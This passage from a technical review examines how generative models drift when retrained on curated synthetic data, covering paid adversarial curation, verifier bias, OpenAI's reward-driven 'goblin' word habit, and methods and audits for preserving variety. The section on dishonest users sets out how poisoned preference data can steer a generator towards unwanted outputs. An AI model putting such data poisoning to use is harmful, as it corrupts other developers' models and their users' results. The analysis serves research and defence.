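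FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with real ones, got much worse in both runs without real data. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unequal classes. Precision, which measures whether individual images resemble real ones, rose in all three settings. Someone checking images one at a time could therefore conclude that the data were improving while the set as a whole moved away from real photographs.

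### Users who want different things

A single reward can't describe users with different tastes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets individual preferences fluctuate around a shared reward and finds that repeated retraining still converges. Without the fluctuations, it converges to the same end point as in Ferbach's analysis.

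Lasting disagreement between two groups has a larger effect, and the outcome depends on whether an output has to please both groups or only one.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where two groups select outputs in turn. A company selects outputs for training, and the public then selects from what the new model produces. If the two sides share some favourite outputs, only those remain, and outputs that just one side likes best are lost. Variety falls faster when the two sides agree completely.

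These results are easy to see for large $K$, because two selections in a row multiply an output's weight by $e^{r_1+r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two sides' rewards. The sum $r_1+r_2$ is highest for outputs where both rewards are highest.

The paper concludes that when the two sides share no favourites, the company's favourites survive and the public only decides which of them remain. Multiplying the weights doesn't give this result. The order of the two selections doesn't affect the product, so the outputs with the highest product would win, and these might be a compromise that is neither side's favourite. The paper's conclusion seems to require that the company's selection affects the model more directly than the public's. That may well be true in practice, since the company runs the training.

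If an output only has to please whoever happens to be choosing, both kinds can survive. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a member of one group makes each pick with probability $q$, and a member of the other group makes it otherwise. For large $K$, the effects of the two rewards now add instead of multiplying:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

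If the groups like entirely different outputs, a share $q$ of the picks always comes from the kind the first group likes, so that kind's share settles at $q$. If tastes overlap, the share can move away from $q$. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how strongly each group's picks favour the other group's outputs, compared with its own. In the long run, the first kind's share stays between $(q-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$ and $q/(1-\kappa)$. For $q = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the range is 22% to 33%. If $q$ is smaller than $\kappa$, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the first kind survives.

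The proof has other conditions too. The outputs that each group rates near its maximum must not overlap, and everything else has to lose ground in every round. It also assumes very large $K$, which matters a great deal for minorities. With only four options, a user often sees nothing from the kind they like. Suppose each user picks their own kind whenever it is on offer, and let $a$ be the share of outputs that the first group likes. The next round's share is then

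$$q\bigl(1-(1-a)^4\bigr) + (1-q)\,a^4$$

The favourites of a group that makes 30% of the picks end up as about 12% of the outputs, and they disappear entirely if the group makes less than a quarter of the picks. An interface that offers four choices could therefore remove a minority's favourites from the data even though the minority picks them whenever they are offered.

### Dishonest users and mistaken checkers

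Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad picks on a rival's platform. Let $\phi$ be the share of picks by dishonest users, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that describes their choices. For large $K$, their update rule gives this change in the honest users' average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r]-\mathbb{E}_t[e^r] = (1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^r,e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

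The first term is never negative. If the dishonest picks are unrelated to what honest users like, the covariance is zero and the dishonest users only slow the process down. The average can fall only if the covariance is negative and large enough to outweigh the honest picks.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the simulated users liked planes most, cars next and trucks least. The researchers altered the preferences in 20% of the pairs. When the alterations were random, the generator still produced a fair number of planes and cars, though the average reward fluctuated and results varied between runs. When the researchers chose alterations to do damage, the generator came to produce mainly the least popular classes.

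The damage built up gradually. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest picks and between 5.47 and 5.65 with five versions of the attack. A generator that produced all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so one round of the attack roughly cancelled the effect of the honest picks. The images did not get noticeably worse, which would make the attack harder to spot.

Adding real data brought the classes closer to their natural proportions but didn't move the generator towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang count this as a failure, as would a company trying to please its users, but it is a success for anyone who wants data that resemble the real world. The attackers in their paper knew how often their changes would reach the training data, which real attackers might not know.

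Honest checkers can mislead a generator too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a model that estimates unknown quantities from data by linear regression. In each round the model generates new data, a checker rejects points that don't fit its own beliefs, and the model learns from the rest. If the checker's beliefs centre on $\theta_c$ and the model's estimate after $k$ rounds is $\hat\theta^k$, then with ever more data per round

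$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta^k - \theta_c \rVert^2 \to 0$$

The model ends up believing what the checker believes. A stricter checker gets it there sooner, but the end point is the same.

This can look like success for several rounds. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 7, and the checker selects for values around 11. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates go 7, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then climbs towards 1. The final model is still better than the first, but stopping after two rounds would have given a perfect one. Without an independent measure of the truth, the developer cannot tell when to stop.

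The same researchers also trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. A checker trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic tenth of that output. The generator's best FID (lower is better) was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Weaker checkers stopped helping earlier or made the generator worse, and retraining without a checker severely degraded it.

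Yi and colleagues had the checker select the best tenth of the images of each digit separately, because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. The same problem appeared when Ferbach's team rewarded confidence. The final images probably still lacked some variety, since the checker tended to reject unusual ways of writing a digit.

A similar test used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that wrote news summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained the model on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no real improvement. Comparing the summaries with human-written ones adds real-world information in every round, so the test shows what a well-informed checker can do. A reward model that is never updated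 would probably do less well.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

Web data contain the outputs of many models, so one company's selection can affect another company's generator. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs. They prove that each model converges under repeated retraining if the share of real data is large enough. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which give each training problem a single optimum. Large neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

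More human selection always raises the reward for a single model in Ferbach's theory, but it can lower the reward when there are two models. The paper illustrates this with a system in which one model writes captions and the other draws pictures. At the system's balance point, adding selected data reduces the caption model's reward. But with the numbers in the example, each round of retraining moves the models further from that point unless they start exactly on it, so the calculation doesn't describe where training would end.

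The effect can still occur in a system that settles down. Suppose users want clear text, and additional selection adds one unit of clarity per round but removes one unit of detail. A second model rewrites the text, and the first model learns from the rewritten version. For each unit of detail missing from the text it receives, the second model produces text that is 0.9 units less clear and still lacks half a unit of detail. Detail settles 2 units below its original level. At that point, rewriting lowers clarity by 1.8 units and selection raises it by 1, so clarity ends up 0.8 units below its original level, even though every pick favoured clearer text.

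Zhang and colleagues tested two image generators on CIFAR-10, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. At first, half of each model's training data was real and half was selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's 8,000 training images, which raised the selected share to 60%. The extra images raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in one setting where that share was larger.

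This happened partly because the additional data included images from the cool model, so some of the added selection favoured the opposite preference. The change also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. The preferences were deliberately extreme, and some outputs were almost a single colour. The experiment shows that more selection doesn't always help, but not how often it makes results worse in practice.

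A further test shows how a company could miss such changes if it tested a model only on its own task. One small language model summarised long articles while another paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other's side. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but their behaviour on the other model's kind of text did.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to networks of many models. The network's stability depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and which models learn from which. Loops in which models feed data back to one another can amplify small changes. Exchanging data also makes the models more alike, even when they start from different real data. The analysis doesn't include human selection, so it can't show whether selection would make the models converge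 faster.

### OpenAI's goblins

After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed it mentioning odd creatures and asked for those words to be included. The check found that ChatGPT was writing "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what followed.

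The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy was instructed to use playful language and show enthusiasm about knowledge. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

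The instructions alone could explain some of this. But OpenAI also compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the differences were.

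This comparison doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin and more likely to score well on a reward for playfulness, so the style could have raised the scores instead. Either way, the word would spread because it is correlated with the reward.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. This is the most likely explanation, since both settings share the same weights, but a different reward that also favoured whimsical language could have produced the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

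OpenAI proposes that the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, that some of those outputs became supervised fine-tuning data, and that models trained on them used the words even more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar verbal habits, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

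GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in its public release, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the proposed loop, but OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the flawed reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. The word counts, the reward's scores and the presence of the words in the fine-tuning data were measured, but the claim that reusing outputs made the habit stronger is an inference. No published experiment tests it by training the same model twice, with and without the creature examples in its fine-tuning data, while keeping the reinforcement learning identical, though OpenAI could run one.

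Even if the loop was real, it differed from Ferbach's model because OpenAI's models also learned from large amounts of other data, and each generation had new training of its own. That is closer to the mixed-data case, in which a favoured feature can spread a long way without replacing everything else.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The usage figures imply that the retirement alone would cut mentions by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw the words as rarely as everyone else. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered creature words out of its training data. It was too late to do this for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned goblins, gremlins, raccoons,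 trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

Filtering by word removes only the habits that somebody has noticed. OpenAI found the goblins because they were funny and easy to count. If the same reward also favoured a certain sentence rhythm or kind of comparison, examples with those habits would have passed through the filter.

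## Ways to keep generated data close to natural data

A developer can limit drift by changing the generator's training objective, the sampling method, or the mix of texts in the final dataset. Most methods tested so far make outputs more varied, which doesn't necessarily make them more like human text, and some make them more varied than human text. A developer with a reliable check for correctness can use a more varied generator and filter out its mistakes.

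### Weighting variety and closeness separately

The usual KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the generator spreads its probability over many outputs. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is low when the generator writes texts that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each quantity its own weight, in a method called Soft Preference Learning. It maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and if a share $s$ of raters prefers A to B, the optimum gives

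$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Raising α reduces concentration because it lowers the exponent on the raters' odds. For example, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the generator starts out equally likely to give either, and β is 0.1, then the trained generator gives A 98% of the time under the ordinary objective (α = 0.1), 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1.

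The drawback is that the other exponent flattens the reference model's odds. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, if raters like two answers equally and the reference model makes one 1,000 times as likely as the other, that answer ends up only twice as likely. Raising β to 1 in the ordinary penalty would also keep the 60–40 split, but leave the 1,000-to-1 odds unchanged. That seems better when the reference model is a base model that writes much as people do. Flattening the odds makes more sense when earlier tuning has already narrowed the reference model.

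Soft Preference Learning works like a temperature of α/β applied to whole texts. Ordinary temperature acts token by token, and raising it soon produces nonsense. Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. With 128 attempts at hard school maths problems, it beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Very high settings of α still reduced quality.

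### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a common right answer grows faster than a rare one because training samples it more often. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. In a toy model with one adjustable number $z_i$ per outcome, training then follows

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

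The second term grows with the outcome's probability $p_i$ and balances the first when $p_i = r_i/\sum_k r_k$. Two outcomes with equal reward therefore end up equally likely, whatever their initial probabilities.

The practical version estimates probabilities from a group of samples. If seven of eight answers use one correct solution and the eighth uses another, each of the seven gets a reward of 8/7 and the eighth gets 8, so the total reward is the same for both solutions. A floor on the estimated probability prevents very large rewards for very rare outcomes.

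This change to GRPO adds almost no computation. On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, it raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44% for causal explanations, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for genetic rules. Results on the causal puzzles ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the floor, with no clear pattern.

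Equal shares can be less natural than unequal ones. If people use a standard proof 15 times as often as an unusual one, a dataset with half of each is more varied than human work. Partial credit causes a worse problem. A mediocre output with a reward of 0.5 gets half the share of a good one with a reward of 1, so if there are 100 mediocre outputs for every good one, the mediocre ones make up 98% of the data.

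The method also needs a way to tell when two outputs count as the same outcome. If eight essays all count as different outcomes, each has an estimated probability of 1/8, so every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation then removes that factor, and the correction has no effect.

### Training towards a chosen target

Instead of maximising a reward, a developer can write down the distribution they want and fit the generator to it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, choose the base model's right answers in their original proportions:

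$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,v(y)}{Z}$$

Here $v(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $Z$ is the share of the base model's answers that are right. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same distribution as β shrinks, so the new part is the training signal. Each output earns

$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-a} - 1$$

up to a cap of 10, where $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

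| Setting | Right answer at half its target share | Right answer at twice its target share | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1 |
| a = 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.41 | −1 |
| a = 0.999 | 0.0007 | −0.0007 | −1 |

When $a$ is low, a correct answer that becomes too common gets a negative reward, which stops it from crowding out the others. Near $a = 1$, all correct answers get almost the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so almost nothing prevents one answer from becoming too common.

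Kruszewski and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They gave the model 256 attempts at each of 200 new problems. Training with $a = 0.25$ led it to solve more problems at least once than any other method compared, and also made its first attempts more accurate than the starting model's. With $a$ at 0.995 or above, first attempts were about as accurate as with reinforcement learning. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty was much more accurate than the starting model on first attempts, but within 16 attempts the starting model had solved more problems.

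GRPO with a strong ordinary penalty (β = 0.1) also prevented much of this loss, with only three problems becoming unsolvable, the same number as with $a = 0.25$. Both methods improved first attempts on fewer problems than unpenalised GRPO did. The evidence comes from one model on one task. The target also preserves the base model's tendencies, including any that differ from people's.

Developers can also change the examples that enter training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes DivPO, which selects preference data to keep good but rare answers. *PRISM* (2026) shows the model several kinds of correct solution before reinforcement learning begins, and reports that this preserves variety during training in maths and code.

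### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling requires no training. The developer asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues, who also measured raters' bias towards typical text, argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any request. That reply is a single well-worn joke when the request is for one joke, but a varied list when the request is for a distribution.

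The table compares three ways of prompting. The first three columns of numbers give variety scores from 0 to 100, averaged over several models. The last two give the accuracy of student models trained on 1,000 maths questions that GPT-4.1 wrote. The same model solved the questions in every case.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Student: Qwen2.5-7B | Student: Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
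| No extra training | – | – | – | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Five at a time | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 32.7% | 45.5% |

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities. Training on questions generated this way improved both student models, whereas training on questions requested one at a time made them worse. Asking for five answers without probabilities produces between 59% and 89% of the gain in variety, so the probabilities account for the smaller part of that gain.

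*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities added. Llama 8B's coverage was 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities added.

In a rare comparison with human behaviour, Zhang and colleagues also had models play people whom a partner was trying to persuade to donate to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, although the replies were still harder to read than human ones. The method requires little beyond longer outputs, but the basic version somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models.

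### Letting a base model write the first draft

Base models write more varied text than tuned ones but make more mistakes, so *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses both. A base model is given three examples and writes a draft, such as a school maths problem with its solution. A tuned model then corrects each draft separately, with instructions to keep the draft's concept.

For maths problems, the average similarity between texts was 0.42 with a tuned Llama model and 0.31 with its base version. Correction hardly changed the spread of similarities. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter student model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K.

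| Who wrote the problems | Who corrected them | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 21.8% |
| Tuned Llama | nobody | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | nobody | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama | tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Correcting the drafts accounts for more of the improvement than using the base model to write them. When tuned Llama corrects the drafts, replacing tuned drafts with base ones adds 4.4 points. That could be chance on a test of this size, though the gap is similar, at 5 points, when GPT-4o corrects them. On one question-answering task and one coding task, the student learned less from base drafts corrected by tuned Llama than from tuned Llama's own data. The method improved on that data only when GPT-4o corrected the drafts.

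Synthetic texts can pass for human individually even when the collection is much narrower than human writing. In another test, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the lower-quality text among three real ones and one synthetic one. It usually had more trouble picking out the tuned model's texts than the base model's. But when each model wrote 500 newsgroup messages, the tuned model missed at least six of the 20 topics, while the base model missed one.

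Correcting text with a tuned model probably preserves its topic better than its wording. Even light edits by tuned models remove many pronouns, which would barely affect a score for similarity of meaning. The method also requires a base model, and many commercial developers don't release theirs.

### Mixing sources

If two generators supply equal shares of a dataset, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match is

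$$\frac{m_1 + m_2}{4} + \frac{m_{12}}{2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the rates at which each generator matches itself, and $m_{12}$ is the rate at which they match each other. Suppose each matches itself 80% of the time. If they match each other 70% of the time, mixing lowers the rate only to 75%. If they match each other 20% of the time, it falls to 50%. A developer can measure this on a few hundred prompts before paying for a second teacher.

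Mixing text from different models dilutes habits specific to one model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Gemma overuses the name Elara in stories, while other models overuse Elias. Combining equal amounts of stories from Gemma and from one of those models roughly halves the excess of each name, but the combined data contain both excesses.

Mixing natural data into a generated dataset dilutes all of the generator's habits at once, but a large reduction takes a lot of natural data. If generated text uses a word three times as often as people do, a dataset that is one quarter natural still uses it 2.5 times as often. Getting to within 20% of the human rate would require 90% natural data. The share of natural data matters more when models retrain on their own output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) notes that collapse in that setting seems to depend on how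 much human data remains.

Developers can also resample generated text to make it more human-like. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists machine-text detectors as a tool for this. In theory, if a perfectly calibrated detector trained on equal numbers of human and generated texts gives a text a probability $d$ of being generated, that text is $(1-d)/d$ times as common in human writing as in the generator's output. Resampling texts in proportion to this ratio would restore human frequencies. A text with a $d$ of 0.8 would get a quarter of the weight of one with a $d$ of 0.5. Real detectors may rely on a formatting habit, in which case resampling corrects little else. Resampling also cannot add texts that the generator never produced.

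### How many samples a frequency audit needs

A frequency audit compares how often features appear in generated text and in human text of the same kind. Suppose people use a word in 1 of every 10,000 responses, a rate known from a very large corpus, and the generator now uses it in 3. The counts approximately follow a Poisson distribution, so a developer can set an alarm threshold that gives false alarms less than 5% of the time.

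| Responses checked | Expected count at the human rate | Expected count at the new rate | Alarm at | Chance of noticing the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 or more | 35% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 9 | 7 or more | 79% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 15 | 10 or more | 93% |

About 30,000 responses give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference from the human rate. If the human rate is also estimated from a sample, the audit needs roughly 60,000 human texts and 60,000 generated responses. Few developers know in advance which word to watch, and testing 10,000 words at the 5% level would produce hundreds of false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all those words below 5% takes about 120,000 responses.

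The audit should count responses that contain the word instead of total uses, because one repetitive response can use it hundreds of times. It also needs many different prompts. If all nine hits come from the same prompt, they are weak evidence of how the generator behaves in general.

A rise in a word's frequency is much harder to detect in the overall rate when it is confined to one kind of request. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses. If a word went from 1 to 3 per 10,000 responses only in a slice that small, the overall rate would rise from 1 to 1.05 per 10,000, and detecting that would take about 25 million responses. Checking the slice separately would still take about 30,000 responses from it.

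When a word has become more frequent in a generator's outputs, a developer can look for the cause by comparing the reward scores of outputs with and without the word, as OpenAI did for "goblin". Developers can run this test on every such word before they collect any synthetic data. The test requires access to the reward scores, so a developer who buys data from another company usually can't run it.

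### Keeping variety without restoring mistakes

The main objection to keeping generated data close to natural data is that natural data contain errors, and developers use rewards partly to remove them. Depending on the method, moving a generator back towards human text could also bring back the errors.

The table uses the earlier example of a maths question with a standard proof and a rarer but equally correct one. It shows the ideal result of each objective when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and it treats all wrong answers as a single output.

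| Objective | Standard proof | Unusual proof | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 53% | 4% | 44% |
| Separate weights, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| Reward divided by probability | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Target of right answers only | 94% | 6% | 0% |

A strong KL penalty brings back many mistakes. Separate weights make the unusual proof more likely but also let some wrong answers return, and more would return if they took many different forms. The last two objectives keep mistakes out. Dividing by probability suits a developer who wants as many methods as possible, while targeting right answers keeps the model's original balance between methods.

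Natural data can go through the same check before it is used as a target. For its programming experiment, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used only human programs that had passed the tests. It compared programs by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's, ignoring comments and variable names. The target therefore contained the different ways people solve a problem, without their failed attempts.

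A less accurate generator is often acceptable for synthetic data if its output is more varied. A generator that is right 30% of the time needs an average of 3.3 attempts per usable answer, against 1.7 for one that is right 60% of the time, so it costs twice as much to run. However, a filter can remove the extra wrong answers but can't add solutions that a narrow generator never writes. The developer still needs a reliable way to check answers and a cap on the number kept per question.

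This reasoning applies less well to a model that talks to users directly, since they see its mistakes. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that adhering less strictly to the checker could be more worrying when the aim is to make a model follow a policy.

Simulated surveys and negotiations have no right answers, so their data should include refusals, inconsistency and bad bargains as often as humans produce them. Essays are an intermediate case, because a developer may want to remove spelling mistakes and false claims but keep arguments from personal experience. The developer can audit word frequencies to check whether first-person pronouns disappeared along with the errors.
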